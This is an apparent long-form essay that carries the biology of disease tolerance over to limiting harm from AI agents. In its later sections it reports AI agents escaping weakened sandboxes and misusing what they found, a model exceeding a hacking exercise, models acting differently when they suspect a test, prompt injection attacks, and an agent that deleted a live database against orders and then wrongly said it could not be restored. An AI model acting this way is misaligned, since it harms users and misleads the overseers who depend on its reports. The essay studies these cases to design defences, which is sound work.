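Each defence gives the first host that has it a 23% fitness advantage. The advantage of resistance shrinks as it spreads, so it stalls at about a quarter of the population, while the advantage of tolerance grows until every host has it. Roy and Kirchner reported that plants attacked by rust fungi fit this pattern, with resistance varying between individuals and tolerance tending to be universal. Read and colleagues suggested that most of the defences animals have evolved may be forms of tolerance.

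The mice in the Edinburgh experiment are an exception to this pattern, because they did differ in tolerance. The feedback also depends on tolerance making infections last longer, so a defence that restored an infected animal's fertility but not its lifespan would not necessarily make the disease more common.

In the example, when every host is tolerant, 65% of them are infected, but each loses only 5%, which is due to tolerance itself. Before tolerance appeared, the average host lost 23% to the disease. Hosts that lack tolerance become worse off, as their losses rise from 23% to 33%.

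### When only some patients get the treatment

Natural selection can eventually spread tolerance to every host, but health services seldom reach every patient. In *Assessing the public health impact of tolerance-based therapies with mathematical models*, Hozé, Bonhoeffer and Regoes (2018) modelled a drug that makes only some infected people tolerant, and compared it with a conventional drug that speeds recovery. In their model, patients who receive the tolerance drug never die of the infection but stay as infectious as before.

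They modelled two diseases. In both, each infected person infects two others early in an outbreak. One disease is chronic, like untreated HIV. Nobody recovers, and it kills in about ten years. The other is acute, like influenza. It lasts two weeks and kills one patient in fifty.

For the chronic disease, the share of people infected rises from 11% with no treatment to 93% when everyone who catches it gets the tolerance drug. In a population of about a million, new infections rise from 140 to 260 a week. Patients are infectious for an average of just under nine years without treatment, allowing for deaths from other causes, and 70 years with it.

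At low coverage, the drug also increases deaths. By the model's equations, the infection causes 44% of all deaths when nobody is treated and about 56% at 15% coverage, because treated patients live on and infect many people, most of whom get no treatment. Deaths fall below the original level only when coverage passes about 43% by the same equations, although Hozé and colleagues put the threshold above 50% in their discussion. The conventional drug doesn't increase deaths at any level of coverage, and it eradicates the disease once coverage exceeds 55%.

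In the acute disease, by contrast, 98% of patients recover even without treatment, so preventing the other 2% from dying barely lengthens the average infection. The tolerance drug increases infections by only about 2%, and deaths fall as coverage grows. Giving both drugs saves more lives than giving the conventional drug alone, because patients recover quickly and fewer die while they are ill. In the chronic disease, adding the tolerance drug to the conventional one brings little or no further benefit to the population.

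Oral rehydration for cholera and dexamethasone for COVID-19 both treat short illnesses, so these results give little reason to worry about either. Hozé and colleagues also see less risk in treating sepsis in hospital, where staff can limit transmission and the bacteria may already be gone.

The paper's results contain an exception to its abstract's claim that conventional treatment always does better, even when pathogens evolve resistance to the conventional drug. In the chronic disease, drug-resistant strains take over completely once coverage of the conventional drug passes 40%, and treating more people then achieves nothing further. Above about 60% coverage, the tolerance drug leads to fewer deaths than the conventional drug, though it still leaves more people infected.

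A tolerance drug would do less harm if it also made patients less infectious. To keep the chronic disease from becoming more common, it would have to cut transmission by 88%, because infections would last eight times as long. For the acute disease, a 2% cut would be enough. Some real drugs have the opposite effect. *Limiting Damage during Infection* (Vale, Fenton and Brown, 2014) cites double-blind trials in which aspirin eased cold symptoms but made patients shed more virus. People who feel better may also meet more people, which the model leaves out. But in mice with tuberculosis, ibuprofen reduced both lung damage and the number of bacteria.

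### How the pathogen evolves in response

The calculations so far mostly treat the pathogen as fixed, but tolerance can also change which strains do best. Biologists often assume that a strain that multiplies faster is more infectious but kills its host sooner, and so has less time to spread. Under this trade-off, the most successful strain grows at an intermediate rate. Tolerance changes the balance by making fast growth less deadly.

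Miller, White and Boots (2006), in *The evolution of parasites in response to tolerance in their hosts*, showed that how parasites evolve in response to tolerance depends on how tolerance works. If tolerance reduces the harm by a constant factor, selection always favours faster-growing parasites. If it works less well against fast-growing strains, selection can favour either faster or slower growth.

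A calculation shows why. Suppose a strain's transmission rate is the square root of its growth rate, and infected hosts die at a rate of 1 plus the harm the strain does. Dividing the transmission rate by the death rate gives a score for how well the strain spreads. In a host without tolerance, let the harm equal the growth rate.

| Growth rate | Score with no tolerance | Score if tolerance halves all harm | Score if tolerance prevents all harm up to a growth rate of 0.5 and none above it |
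|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.57 | **0.71** |
| 1 | **0.50** | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.47 | **0.71** | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Without tolerance, the pathogen's best growth rate is 1. When tolerance halves the harm done at any given growth rate, the best rate rises to 2. The tolerant host then suffers as much as it did before, because half of 2 is 1, while a host without tolerance suffers twice as much. The exact cancellation comes from using a square root, but the shift towards faster growth is general.

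In the last column, tolerance protects the host completely, but only against slow-growing strains. The best growth rate falls to 0.5, and the infection becomes harmless. If tolerance instead gave complete protection up to a growth rate of 2, the best strain would grow at 2, which would not harm tolerant hosts but would badly harm others. Miller and colleagues call such cases apparent commensalism, because the pathogen looks harmless even though hosts may have given up a lot to evolve their tolerance.

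Faster-growing pathogens do not necessarily leave a tolerant population worse off. In Miller and colleagues' model, in which every host is tolerant, total deaths from disease can rise, but deaths relative to population size do not seem to increase. *Tolerance-conferring defensive symbionts and the evolution of parasite virulence* models hosts that get their tolerance from helpful microbes. In that model, by contrast, the parasite always evolves to be more harmful once the microbes arrive, and the host population shrinks under every set of conditions tested.

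### Are damage-limiting drugs "evolution-proof"?

Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics because the drugs kill susceptible ones. Some researchers have therefore hoped that drugs which limit damage without killing the pathogen would be "evolution-proof". Vale and colleagues tested this idea by modelling a pathogen whose toxin harms the host and may help the pathogen spread, but takes resources to make. They calculated how much toxin the most successful strain would make under three kinds of drug.

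| What the drug does | Toxin production that evolves | Share of hosts infected |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralises the toxin | Tends to rise, then falls if the drug is very effective | Rises if the drug is very effective |
| Stops the pathogen from making the toxin | The strain's natural rate of production rises | Stays the same |
| Helps the host withstand all damage | Rises | Rises if the drug is very effective |

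Neutralising the toxin has the best outcome when the drug works very well, because the pathogen still uses resources on a toxin that does almost nothing. Strains that make less toxin then do better, especially if it had contributed little to transmission. A drug that stops toxin production also saves the pathogen those resources, so it doesn't favour these strains. Helping the host withstand damage is arguably the worst case, since the pathogen can become both very common and very harmful.

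Some evidence comes from patients. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects people on ventilators, releases chemical signals that prompt nearby bacteria to make harmful substances together. Mutants that don't respond to the signals save resources and still benefit from what the others make. They are less harmful to the patient. Vale and colleagues describe a study by Köhler and colleagues (2010) in which these mutants became more common over time in untreated patients. Azithromycin, a drug that interferes with the signalling, removed their advantage, and the more harmful strains increased instead.

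That study concerns a drug that acts on the bacteria rather than the host, so it isn't direct evidence about tolerance. A drug that acts only on the host gives the pathogen much less to evolve resistance against, so the hope of avoiding drug resistance is reasonable to that extent. But such a drug can still favour more harmful strains.

Vale and colleagues expect little danger of this in two situations. Some bacteria cause disease only when they get into the wrong part of the body, and they don't spread from there to other people. In other diseases, plausibly including late-stage COVID-19, the immune system does most of the damage, so a more harmful strain doesn't necessarily spread better.

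### Monkeys, mice and finches

Sooty mangabeys, the monkeys that tolerate simian immunodeficiency virus, stay healthy when infected, so they can remain a source of the virus for a long time. The virus has crossed from mangabeys into captive macaques and into people, where it became HIV-2, the less common of the two viruses that cause AIDS in humans. This is strong evidence that a tolerant species can carry a virus that is deadly to other species. It does not show how much tolerance increased the spread among mangabeys, because there is no intolerant group to compare them with.

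Differences between hosts of the same species can also affect how a pathogen spreads. *Salmonella* bacteria cause typhoid in people, and between 1% and 4% of those infected become chronic carriers. In *Salmonella-superspreader hosts require gut regulatory T cells to maintain a disease-tolerant state*, Di Luccia, Massis and colleagues (2025) studied a strain of mice in which about 30% become superspreaders, hosts that cause far more than their share of infections. The superspreaders' droppings contain more than 100 million *Salmonella* per gram, yet these mice gain weight normally and have no diarrhoea. Earlier work by the same laboratory found that they infect healthy mice housed with them.

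The researchers suspected that regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells, were keeping the superspreaders well. They bred mice in which a toxin would kill only these cells, infected the mice, and used an antibiotic to turn them all into superspreaders. When the toxin killed the regulatory T cells, the infected mice lost weight, their guts became inflamed and leaky, and more of them died. Uninfected mice that lost the same cells stayed healthy. The number of *Salmonella* did not change, so the regulatory T cells were providing tolerance rather than resistance. Removing the immune cells that they had been restraining reduced the gut damage and helped the mice survive, again without changing the number of bacteria in the gut.

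Tolerance keeps these heavily shedding mice alive and active. It does not seem to cause the heavy shedding, because infected mice that shed fewer bacteria looked just as healthy. Di Luccia and colleagues did not measure whether mice without regulatory T cells infected fewer mice, but a mouse that dies early has less time to infect others.

Tolerance in house finches can have the opposite effect. The bacterium *Mycoplasma gallisepticum* gives these North American songbirds conjunctivitis (eye inflammation) and spreads when they share feeders. Birds with swollen eyes leave more bacteria on the feeder. Henschen, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *Host Disease Tolerance Predicts Transmission Probability for a Songbird Pathogen*, distinguished two kinds of tolerance. A bird has high tissue tolerance if its eyes swell little for the number of bacteria it carries, and high behavioural tolerance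 if it keeps visiting the feeder despite the infection.

Researchers infected finches from Alabama, where the disease has been present for more than 20 years, and from Arizona, where it arrived more recently. Each infected bird shared a cage and a single feeder with a healthy finch from California for 28 days. The Alabama birds had higher tissue tolerance on average, and birds with higher tissue tolerance were less likely to infect their cagemates. If tissue tolerance and transmission were unrelated, a relationship this strong would appear in fewer than 2% of experiments.

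Behavioural tolerance had no detectable effect on transmission, although an earlier study by Ruden and Adelman had found an increase. The newer experiment is not strong evidence against that finding. The researchers got only half an hour of usable footage of each bird at a time, and half of the birds provided data from only one day. In a small cage with one feeder, even a sluggish bird may also visit the feeder often enough to infect its companion.

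The result for tissue tolerance is more convincing, because it agrees with the earlier study and with what biologists know about how the bacterium spreads. However, captive finches rarely die of the disease, because they have plenty of food and no predators. In the wild, a tolerant bird might spread fewer bacteria each day but live to spread them for longer. Henschen and colleagues also compared birds that already differed in tolerance rather than changing it experimentally, so some other difference between the birds could explain the result.

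These cases suggest that tolerance can reduce transmission when it eases a symptom that helps the pathogen spread, such as swollen eyes or coughing. It is likely to increase transmission if the symptom mainly keeps the host at home or kills it. A single drug or gene may have both effects.

Superspreaders can also affect how a pathogen evolves. In *Superspreading and the evolution of virulence*, O'Neill, White and colleagues (2025) modelled populations with the same average transmission rate, spread evenly across hosts in some and concentrated in a few superspreaders in others. Concentration alone did not change how harmful the pathogen eventually became, but it slowed evolution and meanwhile let more varied strains survive. The pathogen evolved to be more harmful when the superspreaders were also the most tolerant hosts, and milder when they were the most vulnerable, because a harmful strain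 then quickly killed the hosts that spread it best. Tolerance therefore affects other hosts most when it occurs in the hosts that infect the most others.

### The case for tolerance

Resistance has its own long-term problem, because it favours pathogen strains that can evade it. As those strains spread, the host needs new defences. Read and colleagues argue that hosts can win such arms races only temporarily. Pathogens usually have much shorter generations, so they evolve faster. They are also under stronger selection, because a successful defence usually harms the pathogen more than an infection harms the host.

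If a host's tolerance doesn't harm a pathogen, selection doesn't favour pathogens that can overcome it. This is an advantage over resistance, although the pathogen may still evolve to grow faster. The advantage doesn't apply when tolerance reduces transmission. Henschen and colleagues expect the finch bacterium to evolve to cause worse conjunctivitis, which would restore its ability to spread from tolerant birds. More recent samples do cause worse conjunctivitis, although other pressures, including partial immunity in the birds, have also favoured this.

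Vitale and Best (2019), in *The paradox of tolerance*, used models to show that the evolution of tolerance can lead to a parasite's extinction. If defence involves no trade-off, hosts that evolve resistance become as resistant as possible and drive the parasite extinct, while hosts that evolve tolerance become as tolerant as possible and the parasite survives. If there is a trade-off, resistance can no longer eliminate the parasite because, as Roy and Kirchner explained, its benefits no longer outweigh its drawbacks once the disease is rare. The parasite can then die out only through changes in tolerance, and this can happen even if the parasite evolves in response.

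However, the disease disappears because hosts become less tolerant. Infected hosts that die sooner have less time to infect others. In Roy and Kirchner's example, the disease would die out if infection left hosts with less than 35% of their remaining life instead of 50%, because an infected host would then infect fewer than one other on average, even if every other host were susceptible. The feedback that makes tolerance spread can also run in reverse, because when the disease is rarer, the benefits of tolerance are less likely to outweigh its drawbacks. In Vitale and Best's models, the disease disappears because infected hosts die too soon to pass it on, so their results do not show that tolerant hosts can get rid of a disease.

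## What would count as tolerance in an AI system?

For AI, the counterpart of the pathogen is the misbehaviour, rather than the AI system itself, which mostly does useful work. The host is whoever the misbehaviour can hurt, whether a user, a company or a whole society. Pathogen burden becomes the amount of misbehaviour, and the tolerance slope becomes the harm that each instance does. The equation for a population's average loss carries over in the same form:

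expected harm = amount of use × misbehaviour per use × harm per instance

Avoidance reduces how much an AI system is used, resistance reduces how often it misbehaves, and tolerance reduces the harm each time it does. Suppose a company gives a system 10,000 tasks a year, the system misbehaves in 1% of them, and each instance costs £500. The expected harm is £50,000 a year. Halving any one of these three numbers saves £25,000, but halving the number of tasks also halves the work the system does.

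Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, already divides the risk of using AI agents in a similar way. Agents carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. *How we contain Claude across products* separates how likely an agent is to fail from how much damage a failure could do, which Anthropic calls the blast radius. Better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the blast radius has grown as agents have become more capable and gained more access. A blast radius is not quite a slope, because it measures the most damage a failure could do, while a slope measures the average damage per instance.

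### Sorting the safeguards

The table classifies common safeguards by which term they reduce.

| Safeguard | What it reduces | Type of defence |
|---|---|---|
| Not connecting the system to something | Use | Avoidance |
| Training, and refusal of harmful requests | How often the system misbehaves | Resistance |
| Checking actions before they run | How many wrong actions go ahead | Resistance |
| Stopping a misbehaving agent | How long misbehaviour lasts and how far it spreads | Resistance |
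| Narrow permissions | How much each wrong action can reach | Tolerance |
| Backups and reversible actions | How much of the damage lasts | Tolerance |
| Spending caps | How much money the agent can lose | Tolerance |
| Insurance | How much of the loss the victim bears | Tolerance, for the victim |

Stopping a misbehaving agent corresponds to resistance, even though it limits the damage, because biologists count clearing an infection and keeping it from spreading as resistance. If an operator switches off an agent after five wrong actions instead of fifty, the total harm is smaller, but each of those five actions does as much harm as before. "Damage limitation" covers both stopping an agent and making its actions less harmful.

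Narrow permissions are harder to classify, but they count as tolerance here because the host is the whole person or organisation. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. Unless the user connects it to other services, it can reach only the folders the user has selected. If Claude misbehaves, it can still ruin those folders. The virtual machine protects the user's other files as the skull protects the brain, which is closer to resistance. For the user as a whole, Claude misbehaves as often as before but does less harm, which is tolerance.

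The classification also depends on when an action counts as misbehaviour. Suppose an agent tries to delete a company's customer records. If a checking program refuses to send the command, there is one fewer wrong action. If the command reaches a database that the agent can only read, the agent has misbehaved but done no harm. This rule counts only the commands that reach the database, much as biologists count the microbes inside a host rather than the dose. By the same rule, asking a person to approve each action is resistance, although Anthropic lists it as a way to cap the blast radius. Approval does not reduce the damage from a wrong action that the person allows by mistake.

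Backups don't stop an agent from deleting files, but they make the files easy to replace. They don't help if the agent publishes the files, so a safeguard can provide tolerance to one kind of misbehaviour and none to another. Damage is also easier to repair when actions are reversible. If a bank holds each payment for a day, a customer can cancel one that an agent should not have made, provided somebody notices in time.

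A spending cap makes the line on the graph level off. With a cap of £1,000 a month, losses rise with each bad purchase up to £1,000 and then stay there, however many more the agent attempts. Insurance moves a loss from the victim to the insurer, which makes the insured company more tolerant, but society as a whole loses just as much.

Avoidance can mean withholding a whole system or only one of its connections. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the potential damage too great. A company that uses an agent for research but never connects it to the payroll avoids the risk to its payroll while accepting other risks.

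### Two meanings of "containment"

Engineers often talk about "containing" an AI agent, which can mean either tolerance or resistance. In its article on Claude products, Anthropic uses the word for limits on what an agent can reach. One such limit is a sandbox, which isolates the agent and restricts its access to files, tools and networks. An agent can't leak a password that never enters the sandbox, whether the threat is a careless user, an attacker or the agent's own poor judgement.

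Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) uses the same word for detecting and stopping agents that go beyond their task or escape their sandbox. A honeytoken is a decoy, such as a fake password, that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. An agent that uses one reveals that it has strayed, so the operator's software can stop it.

Access limits are mainly tolerance, while detecting and stopping an agent is resistance. Access limits work even if nobody notices the misbehaviour, but they may let it continue indefinitely. A honeytoken can end the misbehaviour, but only if the agent takes the bait, and it does nothing about the harm done before then. Some measures do both. Cutting off an agent's network access reduces the harm by keeping it from sending out stolen files, and limits the spread by keeping it from passing malicious instructions to other agents.

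Limiting access can also make misbehaviour harder to detect. Companies asked Anthropic why their security software could not monitor Claude Cowork. The virtual machine that confined Claude also blocked the security software. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. This is a trade-off between resistance and tolerance, and its cause is much clearer than that of the trade-off in the five strains of mice.

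Someone who hears only that an agent is "contained" cannot tell whether any misbehaviour would do little harm or whether the operator would catch it.

### What current tests measure

Published figures on agents' misbehaviour often measure burden. For example, Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios that gave them a chance to get out of a weakened sandbox. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox, such as credentials or files, in 39% of scenarios, and that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

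This is a fall in burden to about a thirteenth of its earlier level, but it doesn't measure the slope. An agent that borrows a password to read a harmless log counts as one case, the same as an agent that borrows one to wipe a company's records. If each remaining case did thirteen times as much damage as before, the total harm would be about the same.

A separate test distinguishes degrees of misbehaviour. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave agents routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and placed something useful just outside. They recorded whether an agent reached outside, and whether it then used what it found in a way no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Faisal reports that the newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8%.

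These categories describe how far an agent strayed from its task, not how much damage it would have done. The researchers also ran the weak sandboxes inside a hardened one to prevent damage to real systems, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report. The report adds that the scenarios were built to tempt agents, so the results do not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

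Counts of real incidents also measure burden. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. To estimate a slope, researchers would also have to add up the harm those nine runs caused.

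Even the burden can be hard to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for other cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of what its models did and found three incidents. A fourth was in transcripts that this search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as severe.

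### How to measure the slope

The sandbox tests give different models the same scenarios. To measure tolerance, researchers would have to put the same model in different surroundings, just as biologists infect different hosts with the same pathogen.

A company could build two copies of a mock business, with made-up customers, accounts and files. In one copy, the agent would have broad access and there would be no backups. In the other, it would have narrow access and there would be backups. The company would have the agent do 1,000 tasks in each copy, with instructions to misbehave in a certain number of them, and then repeat the test with a different number. After each run, it would add up the value of the work and subtract the cost of the damage and repairs. The results might look like this, although all the numbers here are invented:

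| Instances of misbehaviour per 1,000 tasks | Value with broad access and no backups | Value with narrow access and backups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100,000 | £94,000 |
| 10 | £80,000 | £91,000 |
| 20 | £60,000 | £88,000 |

The slope is £2,000 per instance with broad access and £300 with narrow access, so the second business is much more tolerant. The top row corresponds to general vigour, or health without infection. Narrow access and backups cost £6,000 even when the agent never misbehaves, partly because the agent can do less. Anthropic describes a real example in its chat product, where Claude runs code in a temporary container with no access to the user's files. This keeps the possible damage very small but also limits what Claude can do.

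Suppose better training then reduces misbehaviour from 20 instances to two. The value of the broad-access business rises from £60,000 to £96,000, but each remaining instance still costs £2,000. A test that only counted misbehaviour would detect the improvement but would not show that the business was as intolerant as before.

The test would need some of the same precautions as the mouse experiments. The company would have to count the wrong actions the agent carried out, rather than the number it was told to attempt, and wait for repairs to finish before adding up the losses. It would also need to repeat the test for each new model, because a more capable agent may do more damage with the same permissions.

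The hardest problem is that a few instances may do most of the damage. Suppose 99 in every 100 instances cost £10 each and the other costs £1 million. The average is about £10,000 per instance, but a test with 20 instances has an 82% chance of missing the expensive kind, and the slope would then appear to be only £10 per instance. Such a test is better at measuring tolerance to common, moderate damage than to rare disasters.

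### Fault tolerance and intrusion tolerance

Computer engineers have long designed systems assuming that some parts will fail. Jean-Claude Laprie helped standardise their vocabulary in *Dependable Computing and Fault Tolerance* (1985). A fault, such as a broken chip or a programming mistake, can put the system into a wrong internal state, called an error. If the error affects the service users receive, the system has failed. Engineers use fault prevention to keep faults from arising, and fault tolerance to keep those that do arise from causing failures.

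One common method is to have three computers do the same calculation and to accept the majority's answer. If each computer is wrong once in 100 calculations, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about three in 10,000. A broken computer can go on giving wrong answers, but the other two outvote it. This is tolerance in the biologists' sense. Engineers may also find the broken computer and switch it off, which biologists would call resistance, but computer scientists use "fault tolerance" for both.

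Veríssimo, Neves and Correia (2003), in *Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures*, applied the idea of tolerance to deliberate attacks. In their account, an intrusion occurs when an attack exploits a vulnerability. Designers cannot expect to prevent every intrusion, so they should also keep an intrusion into one part of a system from making the whole system fail. For instance, a company can split an encryption key among five computers so that any three of them together can use it. An attacker who captures two still cannot use the key.

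*The AI Safety Paradox*, an opinion piece from the Collective Intelligence Project, similarly argues that developers should design systems on the assumption that AI agents will sometimes go wrong. Banks train their tellers, but they also limit transactions and flag unusual ones because they expect some tellers to make mistakes or be deceived. These examples include both kinds of defence, since a limit makes each mistake less costly and a flag helps the bank catch it.

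Majority voting is less promising for AI than for hardware, because copies of the same model share weaknesses. If a malicious instruction fools one copy, it may well fool the others. Using different systems may help less than hoped. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson ran a million test cases on 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

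### Where the analogy fails

A pathogen can evolve ways around its host's defences, but it cannot study them and plan. An AI agent may be able to read the rules of its sandbox, find out where a company keeps its backups, or recognise that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, was 36%. cheema finds the meaning of these figures unclear and points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

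An agent's understanding makes both burden and slope harder to measure. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will show a lower burden in testing than in ordinary use. A slope measured with random misbehaviour may also mislead, because an agent that wanted to do damage could delete the backups first. Safeguards the agent cannot change are less vulnerable to this. A bank, for example, can enforce a spending cap whether or not the agent knows about it. Intrusion tolerance is a better guide here than biology because it assumes an intelligent opponent. Some AI safety researchers similarly assume that the model is working against their safeguards when they design and test them.

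Misbehaviour also has no natural unit. Biologists can count parasites in a drop of blood, but if an agent deletes 100 files with one command, it is unclear whether it has misbehaved once or 100 times. If the loss is £1,000, the same harm gives a slope of £1,000 per instance by the first count and £10 by the second. In the Siren test, the newest models' burden was between 21% and 32% if reaching outside the sandbox was enough to count, and about 1% if it was not.

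Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts that reached a related conclusion. They argue that organisations cannot meaningfully identify an agent's deviations without explicit limits on what it may do and explicit criteria for when its behaviour becomes harmful. Setting those limits is difficult, partly because agents may behave differently together than when tested alone. Researchers can still compare two sets of safeguards by applying the same counting rule to both, but they cannot compare slopes from tests that use different rules.

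The third difference is that natural selection shaped animals' defences over many generations, as hosts with worse defences died or left fewer offspring. Companies and governments have had only a few years' experience with AI agents, so there is less reason to expect their existing arrangements to tolerate misbehaviour well. Companies can learn from one another's failures, but there is no large population of societies in which some could fail while others with better defences survived. Unlike natural selection, though, people can foresee a danger and build a defence before anyone is harmed.

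## How well can the damage done by AI agents be limited today?

Security officials doubt that anyone can fully prevent prompt injection. In this attack, someone puts instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a job applicant could hide an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's AI system to approve the applicant for interview.

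In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it treats everything it reads as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable, so the Centre advises reducing both its likelihood and its impact.

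In the worst case, a deceived agent does whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C therefore recommends restricting those tools with ordinary software, rather than relying on the model to recognise an attack. One rule is that an agent reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A company would not let a stranger make payments from its account, so an agent that reads strangers' emails should not be able to make them either. If the remaining risk is too high, the company should consider avoidance, which means not using a language model for the job.

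Models have become good at ignoring injected instructions, at least in tests. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) used 935 such attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Only about two of them (0.2%) worked on an agent with no added defences. But these attacks were already public, and a real attacker can keep rewriting an instruction until it works.

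### Restricting a deceived agent

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a system that restricts agents in this way. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which cannot use tools, reads the outside text. An injected instruction therefore can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break its rules, such as sending a private file to a stranger. It completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

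Microsoft researchers built a similar system, FIDES, and measured what each part of it costs. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how it would handle a request to check three emails for a meeting invitation and add any meeting to the calendar:

1. FIDES fetches the emails and labels their contents as untrusted. It stores the contents in memory and gives the main model only a name for them, so the main model does not read them.
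2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain an invitation. The second model can answer only yes or no.
3. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date, time and guests. FIDES stores these under another name, again without showing them to the main model.
4. The main model asks to create a calendar event using the stored details. Before this happens, an ordinary program checks the labels against a fixed set of rules and blocks the action if it breaks them.

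A malicious email could still make the second model give the wrong answer or the wrong date, but it could not make the agent send the user's files to the attacker, because the model that chooses the actions receives only a yes or no from the emails.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, but none succeeded against FIDES or against an ordinary agent that had to obey the same rules as FIDES. The rules alone were therefore enough to stop these attacks. FIDES also hides text from the main model so that the agent can get more work done under those rules.

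| Simulated setting | Tasks completed, no protection | Tasks completed, rules only | Tasks completed, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent is the one in the "rules only" column. FIDES's completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's.

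Some of this loss will shrink as models improve. GPT-4o often confused the names of stored items, but FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks when it used o1, a better reasoning model. Other losses are by design. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. An attack has the same form, so FIDES has to block these tasks along with the attacks.

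Whether FIDES is worth using depends on how much a successful attack would cost. Suppose each completed task is worth £10. A drop in the completion rate from 84% to 50% then loses about £3.40 per task attempted. If a successful attack would cost £10,000, FIDES pays for itself when it prevents at least one attack per 2,900 or so tasks attempted. An agent that handles a company's payments might well face that much risk, but one that sorts public news articles probably would not.

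These systems are weaker against false information than against false instructions. If a user asks an agent to buy the best-reviewed kettle, a fake review can change what it buys without containing any instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, attacks that planted false data succeeded against CaMeL 23.1% of the time. Another defence, based on randomisation, reduced their success rate from 49.1% to 28.7%. Costa and colleagues did not count similar attacks as successes if they only altered the text an agent produced, so "none" does not mean attackers had no influence.

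### What can be undone

When a harmful action goes ahead, the owner may still be able to reverse it. The simplest method is a snapshot, a copy of files or a database that the owner can restore later. A transaction groups changes so that either all take effect or none do. For instance, if an agent fails halfway through moving money between two accounts, the database undoes the changes already made. An owner can also use staged commits, in which the agent works on a copy and somebody checks the result before it replaces the original.

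All of these require control over the system being changed. If an agent has acted on someone else's system, the agent's owner may have to rely on a compensating action, which offsets the first action without erasing it. Garcia-Molina and Salem developed this idea for databases in *Sagas* (1987), where they split a long task into steps and paired each step with another that reverses its effect. A program that books a flight but then can't find a hotel would cancel the flight, although the airline might keep a fee.

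Some actions are beyond the reach of any of these methods:

| What the agent did | How the owner can respond | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a file | Restore a snapshot | Work done since the snapshot is lost |
| Made a payment | Cancel it before it settles, or ask for a refund | The recipient may refuse or have spent the money |
| Sent a message | Send a correction | The recipient may already have acted on it |
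| Revealed a password | Change the password | Someone may already have used it |
| Revealed private data | Ask people to delete it | Nobody can trace every copy |

A delay can make some of these actions reversible. Just as a bank can hold payments for a day, a company could hold its agent's outgoing emails for ten minutes, although this would make the agent useless for urgent messages.

A case from July 2025 shows that damage done by an AI agent can be undone. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent made by the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that the deletion could not be rolled back, but he tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data. Replit's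 chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

Lemkin was lucky that a deleted database is hard to overlook. He also might have lost the data for good if he had believed the agent, so owners need a way to check the damage without relying on the agent's account.

Damage that is harder to see can outlast the backups made before it began. Suppose a company takes a snapshot every night and keeps each one for 30 days. If an agent starts corrupting a few records a day and nobody notices for two months, every remaining snapshot contains corrupted records. The company would have to find and correct those records one by one.

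### The break-in at Hugging Face

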